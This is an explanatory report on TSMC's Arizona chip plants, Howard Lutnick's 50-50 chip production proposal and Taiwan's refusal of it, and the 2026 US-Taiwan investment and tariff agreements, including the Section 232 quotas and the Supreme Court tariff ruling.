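# TSMC Arizona in US-Taiwan trade talks and Howard Lutnick's 50-50 chip proposal

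## TSMC, Arizona and US tariffs before September 2025

In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States should make half the chips it needs, and that he had proposed this to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Taiwan's government refused. In January and February 2026 the two sides nevertheless signed agreements that lowered US tariffs in return for Taiwanese investment. Much of that money is going into the Arizona plants of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). By July 2026 TSMC's US pledges had reached $265 billion (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion to help the U.S*).

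As of December 2026, the factories are unfinished and the tariffs are unsettled. At a groundbreaking in Phoenix on 4 December, Lutnick said that under 2 percent of the cutting-edge chips Americans used were US-made when President Trump took office, and that the share was headed to 40 and then 50 percent, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). The Supreme Court threw out the legal basis of Trump's country-wide tariffs in February. Taiwan's traditional industrial and farm goods now face a 10 percent tariff under a different law, US officials have proposed 15 percent, and the US has not yet imposed a broad tariff on chips. Taiwan's cabinet gave this account of the tariffs in 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果 政院：台稅率為最低級別「15％不疊加」* (2026).

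### What TSMC makes, and why AI needs it

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs and sells none of its own. It pioneered this business in 1987, and its customers include Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Chips are made in factories called fabs, where machines build up circuits in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A large fab needs up to 100 megawatts of power, and a single 30-centimetre wafer takes about 2,200 gallons of water, according to *Taiwan—The Silicon Island* (Jones and Krulikowski, 2024), a briefing by two economists at the US International Trade Commission.

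Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process by a length in nanometres. The number once described a physical part of the transistor but is now only a label, with smaller numbers for newer processes. "Leading-edge" has no fixed meaning, but the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) follows the US Commerce Department in defining it as 5 nanometres or smaller, and uses "advanced" for anything below 10.

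A newer process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity per calculation. The lower power use gives phones longer battery life and largely determines how much computing an AI data centre can do, because power and cooling limit how many processors can run there at once. TSMC's advanced chips are the core of both the general-purpose processors in large data centres and the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC* (April 2024). An AI processor also needs advanced packaging, which joins finished chips and memory into one working unit, so a country with a fab but no packaging plant can't make an AI processor from start to finish.

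### How much of the world's output is Taiwanese

Figures for Taiwan's share run from under a fifth to over nine tenths. Most of the spread comes from people measuring different things.

- Taiwan has about a fifth of all chipmaking capacity, old processes and new together. Jones and Krulikowski give roughly 21 percent for 2021. Statista's *Global 200mm+ commercial semiconductor fab capacity share of Taiwan* (2024), which uses industry association data, gives 18 percent for 2022.
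- In the foundry business the share is much larger. Taiwan's four biggest foundries took nearly 70 percent of world foundry revenue in early 2023, on Jones and Krulikowski's count, and Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, a book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, puts the island's share of the foundry market at over 78 percent. Measured by capacity, it was only about 46 percent in 2023, according to TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023).
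- For capacity below 10 nanometres the famous figure is 92 percent, with South Korea holding the other 8. It comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, in a report of April 2021 that used capacity data for 2019. The association's later numbers, which Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* relays, give South Korea 31 percent in 2022 and so leave Taiwan with 69.
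- TSMC alone makes over 90 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), the U.S. Department of Commerce said in 2024. This is a company's share, and it takes in whatever TSMC makes abroad.

The distinction between a company's revenue and the location of its factories matters more as TSMC's Arizona site grows. A wafer that TSMC makes in Phoenix still counts towards a Taiwanese company's revenue, so Taiwan's share of foundry revenue could hold steady while production moved to the United States, and only capacity figures would show the change. Taiwan's share is also sometimes stated more loosely. Nusca (2025) wrote in *Why the U.S. wants to move half its chip production needs stateside* that Taiwanese producers make two of every three semiconductors in the world, which is about right for foundry revenue but far too high for chips in general.

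### From $12 billion to $165 billion in Arizona

TSMC chose Arizona in May 2020, during Trump's first term. It announced plans for one 5-nanometre fab that would have a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month and create about 1,600 jobs (TSMC, 2020). The company planned to spend roughly $12 billion between 2021 and 2029 and start production in 2024. It made clear that it expected government help, calling US investment policy "crucial to the success of this project".

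The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, offers chipmakers grants, loans and a tax credit for building in the United States. TSMC added a second fab to its Arizona plans that December and a third in April 2024, bringing the planned investment to more than $65 billion. Under preliminary terms that month, the Commerce Department proposed up to $6.6 billion in grants and about $5 billion in loans. TSMC said it would also claim the tax credit, worth up to 25 percent of qualifying capital spending. If the whole $65 billion qualified, the credit would be worth about $16 billion, more than twice the proposed grants.

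Those terms were not binding, but the final award, made in November 2024, was. Under it, the department pays out the grant as TSMC reaches construction, production and commercial milestones, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*. Trump had won the presidential election ten days earlier, and he and Republicans in Congress had talked of repealing the CHIPS Act. The binding contract protected TSMC's funding even if they repealed it, as Axios' *Biden administration finalizes $6.6 billion TSMC award* (2024) noted.

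On 3 March 2025 Trump, with TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, beside him at the White House, announced that the company would spend another $100 billion in the United States, as Tang and Price (2025) reported in *TSMC will spend $100 billion to expand chip manufacturing in U.S*. The money was for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, bringing the total to six fabs and $165 billion. TSMC (2025) gave no opening date for any of the additions. For AI the packaging plants were as important as the fabs, because TSMC had none in the United States and would have had to send processors made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging.

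By September 2025, one of the six fabs was producing chips. It began volume production in late 2024, just within the target TSMC set in 2020, using a 4-nanometre process slightly newer than the one originally planned. The U.S. Department of Commerce said early yields, the proportion of chips that work, matched those of similar fabs in Taiwan. But TSMC had been making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan since the end of 2022, so Arizona was a full generation behind. NIST, the federal agency that houses the CHIPS programme, listed the second fab, for 3-nanometre chips, as due to start in 2028, and the third, for 2-nanometre and newer chips, by the end of the decade.

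Even before the March 2025 expansion, the Commerce Department expected the United States to make about 20 percent of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030, and the Semiconductor Industry Association expected it to have 28 percent of global capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032, up from zero in 2022. Both figures are shares of global manufacturing, so they are not directly comparable with Lutnick's 50 percent, which is a share of the chips Americans use.

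### The two tariff threats

Trump announced the reciprocal tariff, a duty on most imports with a separate rate for many countries, on 2 April 2025. Taiwan's rate was 32 percent. Despite the name, US officials did not derive it from Taiwan's own tariffs. They took the US goods deficit with Taiwan in 2024, divided it by US goods imports from Taiwan, and halved the result (the amounts are in billions of dollars):

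$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{73.9}{116.3} \approx 32\%$$

This formula gives a high tariff rate to a place that sells the United States many servers and buys much less in return, whatever its trade policy. A week later Trump suspended the higher rates for 90 days and charged 10 percent while governments negotiated. From 7 August the rate on Taiwanese goods was 20 percent, on top of ordinary customs duty. Japan and South Korea had by then agreed to rates of 15 percent.

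Trump's April order exempted semiconductors from the reciprocal tariff, and within days he exempted computers, servers and smartphones as well. The tariff still applied to machine tools, plastics, farm produce and similar goods. Chips and information technology products, which faced the second threat, make up more than 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States, and those traditional goods a little over 20 percent, according to Taiwanese cabinet figures reported by 台灣好新聞.

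Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows a president to restrict imports of a product on national security grounds, including through tariffs.

1. The Commerce Department opens an investigation, on its own initiative or at someone's request, and consults the Defense Department.
2. Within 270 days the commerce secretary reports to the president on whether the imports threaten to impair national security, and recommends a response.
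3. The president has 90 days to accept or reject the finding and choose a remedy, and 15 more to put it into effect. He can also negotiate with the exporting countries first, and act later if the talks fail.

Congress does not vote at any stage, and the law sets no maximum tariff rate. The law also defines security loosely enough to include the economic health of the affected industry, so officials could easily find that imported chips threaten security.

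The Commerce Department opened its investigation of chips, chipmaking machinery and products that contain chips on 1 April 2025. It had 270 days, until late December, to report to the president. Throughout the summer, Taiwan was negotiating over a tariff whose rate, scope and start date had not been set. On 6 August, Trump spoke of a tariff of about 100 percent on chips, with an exemption for companies that were building in the United States. Lutnick has described the same design, a broad tariff that spares firms committed to US manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. TSMC could expect to qualify for the exemption, but a smaller Taiwanese chipmaker with no American plant could not. Lutnick was responsible for the report to the president and was also one of the officials negotiating with Taiwan.

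### The silicon shield

Apart from cost, Taiwan was wary of moving fabs because many people there believe that the chip industry helps keep the island safe. This idea is known as the silicon shield, after a 2001 book by the journalist Craig Addison. The argument is that an attack would stop the fabs and hurt China too, since China and Hong Kong together bought 58 percent of Taiwan's semiconductor exports in 2022, according to Jones and Krulikowski. The United States also has a self-interested reason to defend Taiwan, because it cannot replace the island's best chips. Tung gives an official's version of the argument, linking the resilience of the world's chip supply to peace in the Taiwan Strait.

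The main doubt is whether chips would deter China at all. Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory, and a leadership prepared to accept war and sanctions might well accept a chip shortage too. US export controls have already cut Chinese firms off from many of TSMC's most advanced products, so the 58 percent figure probably overstates what China has to lose. The long peace doesn't settle the question, because it could have lasted without the shield.

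The American half of the argument is more plausible, but Arizona could weaken it, because each leading-edge fab in Phoenix makes the United States a little less dependent on Taiwan. US officials saw this dependence as a danger to their own country. Nusca reported that Lutnick cited the threat of a Chinese invasion when he asked for half of production.

### Who negotiates

The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979, so Washington and Taipei deal with each other through two nominally unofficial bodies instead of embassies. These are the American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation that the State Department funds, and its counterpart in Washington, the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States. Senior officials still conduct the negotiations, and in 2025 Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, led a team that negotiated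 with Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Agreements are signed through the two offices. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes the January 2026 deal as signed under their auspices.

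## Lutnick's 50-50 proposal and Taiwan's refusal, September and October 2025

Lutnick made his proposal public in an interview that the US cable network NewsNation released over the weekend of 27 and 28 September 2025, while Taiwan's negotiators were in Washington for another round of tariff talks. "The idea that I pitched them was, let's get to 50-50," he said, with each side producing half. He said the United States was making 2 percent of the chips it needed when he took office and that he wanted to leave with the share at 40 percent, then raised that target to 50 percent, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. He thought reaching 40 percent by the end of Trump's term in January 2029 would take more than $500 billion of investment in the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary Pressures Taiwan*. At the time of the interview, TSMC had pledged about a third of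 that amount.

Lutnick's reasons were mainly military. He said that Taiwan is 80 miles from mainland China and that Beijing openly says it will take the island. A war could stop shipments of the chips that go into American weapons, including drones. Lutnick said he had asked the Taiwanese how, if they made 95 percent of the chips, he could get them to protect Taiwan, and whether they would come by plane or by boat. He argued that with half of production at home, the United States would still be "fundamentally reliant" on Taiwan but could act if it had to.

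Lutnick also tied chips to American protection. He said the United States needed Taiwan's help in reaching "reasonable self-sufficiency" in order to protect it, and suggested that Taiwan could expect "some kind of security guarantee" in return, according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). Chung's *Has Lutnick signalled the end of Taiwan’s ‘silicon shield’ against Beijing?* reported this as a warning that Washington could not otherwise promise to defend the island. This goes slightly further than Lutnick's quoted words, which set a condition without saying what would happen if Taiwan refused. The United States has no formal commitment to defend Taiwan.

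The 95 percent figure is far too high for chips in general, though it is roughly right for the most advanced ones. Taiwan supplied about 44 percent of the logic chips and 24 percent of the memory chips the United States imported in 2023, according to trade commission data cited in The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Contradicts Lutnick on 50-50 Chip Proposal*. Those figures leave out chips that arrive inside finished phones and servers, so they understate American dependence, but probably not by enough to make 95 percent accurate for chips in general.

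### Three readings of "50-50"

News organisations described three different plans under the same name.

- The United States would make half the chips that Americans use. Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025) took it this way, and this reading fits the interview best, because Lutnick spoke of a market share in the chips "we need for American consumption".
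- Taiwan would move half of its own production to the United States. TaiwanPlus' *US Eyes Half of Taiwan’s Chip Production* (2025) reported this version. Daily Sabah's *Taiwan says 'will not agree' to 50-50 chip production deal with US* gave it too, in the same article as the quotation about American consumption.
- Companies would have to match each imported chip with one made in the United States, or pay a tariff. Chun and Gorin, reporting for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, presented Lutnick's words as a rule of this kind.

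An example with invented numbers shows how much the plans differ. Suppose Americans use 100 advanced chips a year, all from Taiwan, and Taiwan makes 400 in total. Making half of the chips Americans use in the United States would require moving production of 50 chips, an eighth of Taiwan's output. Moving half of Taiwan's output would mean moving production of 200 chips, four times as many, and the United States would then make twice as many chips as it uses.

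The difference between splitting American demand evenly and relocating half of Taiwan's output widens as demand grows. If American demand doubled to 200 chips while the new fabs were going up, the United States could make 100 and Taiwan could keep selling it 100, so no production would have to leave the island. If half of Taiwan's output were relocated, Taiwan would lose half its industry however fast the market grew.

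The one-for-one rule gives 50 percent by simple arithmetic. If companies make $D$ chips in the United States and import $M$, the domestic share of American supply is

$$\frac{D}{D+M}$$

which is one half when $D = M$. With demand at 100, that means 50 made at home and 50 imported. The result holds only if the US-made chips are sold in the United States and every company complies. A company that would rather pay the tariff pulls the share down. The rule also has no particular connection to Taiwan, since a company could meet it with chips from Intel's or Samsung's American fabs.

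This idea was public two days before the interview aired. On Friday 26 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lutnick had floated it with semiconductor executives. Tanna and Khanna, summarising the story for Reuters, wrote that companies failing to keep a 1:1 ratio over time would face a tariff, and that a company pledging to build in the United States would get credit for the promised volume, so that it could import duty-free until its plant was complete. The tariff would apply to each imported chip beyond the number made domestically, according to Reason's *Trump's 100 Percent Chip Tariff Could Make It More Expensive To Build* (2025). A White House spokesman said that people should treat reports about policy as speculation until an official announcement. Since Lutnick was behind both ideas and both arrive at one half, it's easy to see why reporters merged them. But one is a tariff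 rule for companies, which Washington could impose alone, and the other was a request to a foreign government. (The duty-free quota in the January 2026 deal is looser than one-for-one: 2.5 times a firm's planned US capacity during construction and 1.5 times afterwards, according to KPMG's *e-Tax Alert* (2026).)

None of the three versions specified which chips counted. The Tom's Hardware article *Washington's ambition for a 50/50 semiconductor deal with Taiwan* quotes Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, as complaining that 50-50 "lacks a workable definition". Kuo asked whether it covered only advanced processes or also older ones and packaging, and whether it meant chips used in the United States or chips that American companies need. US factories already make vast numbers of cheap chips for cars and power systems, so a rule based on the number of chips could show a high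 American share without a single AI processor. Lutnick's starting figure of 2 percent makes sense only for the most advanced chips, because the United States makes 10 to 12 percent of the world's chips overall. He added to the confusion in January 2026, when he said the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production to the United States, as DW reported.

### Taiwan's answer

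Taiwan's economics ministry said at first that it couldn't comment on the US position and would handle the matter cautiously. On 1 October, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun returned to Taipei from the talks and told reporters that 50-50 was an American idea, that her team had never committed to it and had not discussed it in this round, and that Taiwan would not agree to it. The cabinet added that such a condition "goes against Taiwan-US supply chain cooperation", according to the Taipei Times (2025).

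Cheng was refusing a quota, but she made clear at a press conference the next day that she wasn't refusing to build more in America. She said she understood that Washington wanted enough domestic capacity to meet domestic demand, according to Reuters' *Taiwan considers high tech strategic partnership with United States*. Taiwan would help by extending its supply chains rather than relocating them. This corresponds to the case in the invented example where American demand grows and Taiwan's output stays the same.

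Cheng called her alternative the "Taiwan model". 張, a reporter at the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, listed its four parts:

1. Companies plan their own investments, and the government coordinates.
2. The government provides credit guarantees, which make it easier for companies to borrow for American projects.
3. The two governments develop industrial clusters in the United States, drawing on Taiwan's science parks, the planned districts where its chipmakers and their suppliers work side by side.
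4. Washington helps with land, water, electricity, visas and regulation.

The clusters were the most substantial part of the model, because a fab depends on dozens of specialist suppliers and a small chemical or parts firm can't easily set up in Arizona by itself. The model also left the decisions to companies. TSMC took no part in the talks, although the dispute was about its factories.

In return, Taiwan wanted a tariff rate below the provisional 20 percent, and it wanted the new rate to replace ordinary customs duty instead of adding to it. Focus Taiwan's *Vice Premier touts 'Taiwan model' for U.S.-bound investment* (2025) reported that Taiwan also wanted preferential treatment under Section 232 for semiconductors and other products. The Section 232 terms mattered more to Taiwan than a few points off the 20 percent, because chips and other technology products made up most of its exports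 to the United States. To get both concessions, Taipei had offered more investment, larger purchases of American energy and defence spending above 3 percent of GDP. A Taiwanese delegation had also said it would buy $10 billion of American farm goods over four years.

Lutnick said he had pitched 50-50 to Taiwan, and Cheng said her team had not discussed it. Both statements can be true, although Ars Technica called the American claim "seemingly false". Cheng's denial, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan’s negotiator says will not agree to 50-50 chip production deal*, covers "this round of talks", which ran from 25 to 29 September, but the two sides had been meeting since April. She also said Taiwan had never made a commitment, which is compatible with Lutnick having asked for one. He gave no date for his pitch in the widely quoted passages, and he could have made it in an earlier round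 or outside the formal agenda. Kuo also suggested that the two sides could not discuss the split substantively because nobody had defined it.

This reconciliation does not explain why Lutnick didn't bring up 50-50 when he met Cheng's delegation during the September round, if it was as central to US policy as he said. And if he meant that Taiwan was already weighing the offer, Cheng directly contradicted him. The Commerce Department did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

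### The reaction in Taiwan

Taiwan's opposition parties attacked the proposal harder than the government did. Hsu Yu-chen, a legislator from the Nationalist Party (KMT), the largest opposition party, called it "exploitation and plunder". The party's chairman, Eric Chu, said nobody could sell out Taiwan or TSMC, or undermine the silicon shield. Huang Kuo-chang, who led the smaller Taiwan People's Party, said it would "hollow out the foundations of Taiwan's technology sector".

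The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had also refused, so the parties were fighting over whether it could be trusted to keep refusing. Denny Roy of the East-West Center recalled in Asia Times that KMT politicians had already called for retaliatory tariffs and for TSMC to suspend its American investments, and that in March former president Ma Ying-jeou had accused the government of "selling TSMC" to Washington as a protection fee. Chinese state media made much the same charge. Hioe (2025), in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*, thought Lutnick had made it harder for President Lai Ching-te's government to counter the belief that America would use Taiwan and then abandon it. Hioe was also unsure whether the proposal was settled administration policy or Lutnick's own initiative.

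The opposition's language fits a plan to relocate half of Taiwan's chip industry much better than a plan for the United States to make half the chips it needs. If Lutnick meant the second, most of Taiwan's production would stay where it was.

### Whether it could be done

Almost every analyst who commented thought the timetable impossible. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute said the United States could not reach Lutnick's goals in Trump's second term, but would move faster if it first concentrated on one kind of chip, such as 3-nanometre chips. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation compared Taiwan's output of 5.7 million wafers a month with 1.12 million in the United States in 2022, which might rise to 3.4 million by 2030. The Taiwanese figure looks too high. Ezell gave American output as 10 percent of world capacity, which would make Taiwan's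 share about half, but Taiwan's share is nearer a fifth in industry data. His conclusion about timing doesn't depend on that figure, because fabs take years to build.

Kuo expected TSMC's American plants to have 10 to 15 percent of its worldwide capacity by 2030 and 25 to 30 percent once all six Arizona fabs were running, around 2032. Tom's Hardware pointed out that by some definitions this would cover half of American demand for advanced chips. Meeting half of US demand is therefore plausible in the early 2030s, but the American plants could not produce half of Taiwan's output even with every announced fab finished. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, was more doubtful even about meeting half of US demand, because it expected that demand to grow faster than American production.

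Cost is another objection. Chips from TSMC's Arizona fab reportedly sell for about 30 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. Apple or Nvidia can absorb that, but a company with thin margins would find that harder, and buyers have little reason to pay extra for chips a generation or two behind Taiwan's best. A tariff could close the price gap, but only by making imports more expensive. The magazine Reason argued that a tariff would also make American chip plants harder to build, although the credit for pledged capacity would soften this for companies already building.

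### The security argument

*Can Lutnick's Chip-for-Chip Idea Work?* (Brazil, 2025) made the fullest case for the plan. Matt Brazil, who once managed security at an Intel fab in China, described Taiwan as a single point of failure because a blockade, war or earthquake there could halt American production of cars and weapons almost overnight. Ordinary buyers won't pay to avoid that risk, so Brazil argued that the government has to make them. Brazil wanted a strict version of the one-for-one rule, in which a company's tariff waiver would expire once its US fab reached volume production, and the company would owe duties retroactively if it missed its milestones. Even so, Brazil thought the plan would fail without enforceable production targets and incentives for customers to buy the chips.

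American fabs would insure against only part of the loss, because they rely on lithography machines from Europe and on light-sensitive coatings and other materials from Japan, which a war in East Asia could also cut off. Brazil answered that many equipment and chemical suppliers are American and that suppliers tend to follow their customers. That argument is reasonable over a decade but doesn't help much with a crisis in 2027.

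Lutnick's own version of the argument, that the United States can't protect Taiwan unless it makes its own chips, is weaker. Roy pointed out that an F-35 fighter takes 18 months to build and a destroyer takes five years, so losing Taiwan's chips wouldn't slow deliveries of new weapons until months or years later. US forces could still respond to an invasion with the weapons they have. Ezell's argument that the United States would need chips to keep fighting in a long conflict is stronger, but it supports securing the military's supply rather than making half of all the chips the country uses.

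Taiwan was concerned about whether the United States would come to its defense at all. Roy wrote that earlier administrations valued the island mainly for its strategic position in Asia and secondarily for its chips, and that Trump doesn't seem to share this view. If chips are now the main reason to defend Taiwan, giving them up is dangerous. In 2023, Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, had suggested that America could abandon Taiwan once it no longer needed its chips, and Roy considered Lutnick's proposal a milder form of the same idea.

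Arisa Liu, a researcher at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, described the American position more sympathetically in the Taipei Times (2025), as an attempt to turn the silicon shield into resilience shared by the two countries. Hioe, too, granted that closer trade ties might give Washington more reason to defend the island. This is much easier to believe if the United States still buys half its chips from Taiwan than if half of Taiwan's industry has left. Hioe didn't expect Taiwanese voters to accept the argument either way, and thought Taipei might take steps that looked like compliance and draw the matter out.

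## The 2026 agreements: Taiwanese investment in return for lower tariffs

On 15 January 2026, three and a half months after Cheng ruled out a 50-50 split, the two representative offices signed an investment memorandum. Neither government's summary of the memorandum mentions a split. The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which covers tariffs and market access, followed on 12 February. Eight days later the Supreme Court struck down the tariff that both texts had reduced. As of late November, Taiwan's government had not sent either text to its legislature.

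### The memorandum of January 2026

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* gives these main terms:

- Taiwanese chip and technology companies will make new direct investments of at least $250 billion in American production of advanced chips, energy and AI.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies invest further, across the whole chip supply chain.
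- The two sides will set up industrial parks in the United States.
- The reciprocal tariff on Taiwanese goods will be no more than 15 percent, down from 20, and generic drugs and aircraft components will be free of it. Section 232 duties on car parts, timber and wood products will also be no more than 15 percent.
- Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States will get a duty-free quota under any future Section 232 duty on chips.

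Cheng got much of what she had called the Taiwan model, including the guarantees, the clusters and a lower tariff rate. The fact sheet contains no US commitment to the practical help she had also wanted, such as help with land and visas.

Bloomberg added the two sums together in a story that TTNews ran as *Taiwan Trade Pact Pledges $500 Billion for US Chipmaking*. The total is close to what Lutnick had said it would take to reach 40 percent, but the second $250 billion is the amount of borrowing that Taiwan is prepared to guarantee, and companies may never borrow that much. If a Taiwanese chemical supplier borrowed $80 million for a plant in Arizona, for example, Taiwan's government would pay only if the supplier defaulted, to cover the lender's loss. Lutnick told CNBC that the guarantees would mainly benefit small and medium-sized firms, and $250 billion, more than TSMC's whole Arizona plan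 at the time, is a lot of debt for firms of that size.

The first $250 billion is also less firm than it looks. Cheng said the memorandum set no deadline and left the timing to the companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). It was also unclear whether the figure included TSMC's existing $165 billion. The Commerce Department calls the investments "new", but if the older pledge counts, only $85 billion of the total is new. The US trade representative's office (USTR) later used weaker language than the Commerce Department, writing in its *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* that the memorandum "contemplates" that Taiwanese companies will significantly increase their investments.

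### What the February agreement added

While the memorandum mostly covers what Taiwanese companies will do in America, the reciprocal trade agreement mostly covers what American exporters can do in Taiwan. Taiwan agreed to remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers and to give better access to American goods, including cars, machinery, beef, pork and dairy products. It will accept cars built to US safety and emissions standards, and medicines and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, without further requirements. It also promised to ban imports made with forced labour.

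Taiwan also plans to buy more American goods from 2025 to 2029: $44.4 billion of liquefied natural gas and crude oil, $15.2 billion of aircraft and engines, and $25.2 billion of power and industrial equipment. The total is $84.8 billion, or about $17 billion a year. Taiwan's trade surplus with the United States was a record $150 billion in 2025, so a year's purchases would offset little more than a tenth of it, even if Taiwan would otherwise have bought none of these goods.

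The agreement settled how the United States would apply the 15 percent tariff. Taiwanese officials describe the rate as "not stacked", meaning it includes the ordinary customs duty (the most-favoured-nation or MFN rate, which the United States charges most trading partners). A product with an ordinary duty of 4 percent would be charged 15 percent in total, down from 24 percent when the duty was added to the earlier 20 percent tariff. A product with an ordinary duty of 18 percent would be charged only that 18 percent. Exporters of machine tools or plastics therefore gained more than the drop from 20 to 15 percent suggests.

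### The duty-free quota

A company building new chip capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duty during an approved construction period. Once the plant is complete, the multiple drops to 1.5. A company building a plant designed to make 100,000 wafers a year could import up to 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year duty-free during construction and up to 150,000 afterwards.

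The two multiples fit together neatly. When the plant opens, the company loses 100,000 wafers of duty-free imports and gains 100,000 wafers of its own American output, so its duty-free supply stays at 250,000. If the plant runs full and the company uses its whole quota, the American share of that supply is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{100{,}000 + 150{,}000} = 40\%$$

The same calculation for the one-for-one rule that Lutnick had floated in September gives 50 percent. Forty percent is also the lower of Lutnick's two targets, but the match could be a coincidence, since the Commerce Department presents the quota only as a reward for investing and does not link it to a target share.

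A company's American share would be higher if it imported less than its quota. If the plant made only 80,000 wafers and the company still imported 150,000, the share would fall to about 35 percent. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the later quota as 1.5 times a company's US output, which would cut imports to 120,000 in that case and keep the share at 40 percent, but the Commerce Department's text refers to capacity. The quota limits only duty-free imports, so a company can import any number of additional chips if it pays the duty, which is reduced during construction.

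Some reports got the base of the calculation wrong. TTNews, for example, wrote that companies could import 2.5 times their "current capacity". On that reading, a company building its first American plant would get no quota, because it has no current capacity there.

The Commerce Department's summary gives no unit for capacity. A company that imports its most expensive chips would benefit more from a quota in wafers than from one in dollars. It is also unclear whether a plant already running in January 2026, such as TSMC's first Arizona fab, counts as new capacity. Cheng said the day after the signing that the two sides had not yet finalised the rates and quotas.

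### What the quota is worth without a broad chip tariff

How much a tariff-exempt quota saves a company depends on the duty it would otherwise owe. If each imported wafer were worth $20,000, an invented price, a full quota of 250,000 wafers would cover $5 billion of chips a year. The quota would save the company nothing if those chips carried no duty, $1.25 billion a year if the duty were 25 percent, and $5 billion at the 100 percent that Lutnick threatened for companies that don't build in America.

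So far there is almost no duty to avoid. The Commerce Department's Section 232 investigation found that chip imports harm national security, but in January 2026 Trump held off on a broad tariff and told officials to negotiate with the main exporting countries. He imposed a 25 percent duty only on a narrow group of advanced chips. TTNews linked the duty to a deal that let Nvidia ship its H200 AI processors, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to China. The duty falls on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad.

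The 25 percent US semiconductor tariff is narrow, as Stan (2026) explained in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. It applies to three customs categories for data-processing machines and their parts, and within those only to logic chips in certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. Seven uses are exempt, including research, consumer electronics and, most importantly, American data centres. Because of the data-centre exemption, importers paid little or no duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. If the tariff had applied to their full value, importers would have owed about $36 billion.

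The data-centre exception may not last. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of it by 1 July, but had not published one by 27 August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in June that ending the exception would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The group has a strong incentive to estimate high because its members would pay much of the duty, but $36 billion in half a year suggests that the direct cost alone would be very large.

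On 2 September Lutnick said a wider chip tariff was coming, with the kind of exemption for companies producing in the United States that Trump had described in August 2025. He called the policy "targeted" and "thoughtful", according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Taken literally, a full exemption would be better for TSMC than the memorandum's quota, which has a ceiling.

The administration has not imposed this tariff. According to 台灣好新聞, Taiwan's cabinet confirmed on 26 November that Washington had yet to issue Section 232 duties on chips and products containing them, beyond the narrow January measure. The cabinet argued that Taiwan had secured the best available treatment in advance. That description is fair, but the quota protects Taiwan against a tariff that may never come, and the investment it is supposed to reward has already begun.

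### The Supreme Court ruling and the replacement tariffs

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind the reciprocal tariffs, does not let a president impose tariffs. The ruling removed the legal basis for the 15 percent reciprocal rate, the main term of the February agreement. It did not affect Section 232 duties, which rest on a different law. Taiwan's cabinet says the memorandum also remains valid, and since May Washington has been phasing in the promised relief for car parts, wood products and some metal aircraft parts.

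Trump replaced the reciprocal tariffs in stages. He first imposed a 10 percent duty on imports from every country, on top of ordinary duty, until 24 July. He used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary duty for up to 150 days. Meanwhile, USTR opened two investigations under Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs in response to foreign trade practices that USTR judges unfair.

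According to *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* (Hsiao, 2026), the first investigation led to duties of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies for failing to ban goods made with forced labour or to enforce a ban. Taiwan had promised such a ban in February, but the agreement containing the promise was not in force. Taiwan got the lowest rate, 10 percent including ordinary duty, with 2,231 products exempt. Cheng immediately said that this rate was provisional and depended on the second investigation, according to *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

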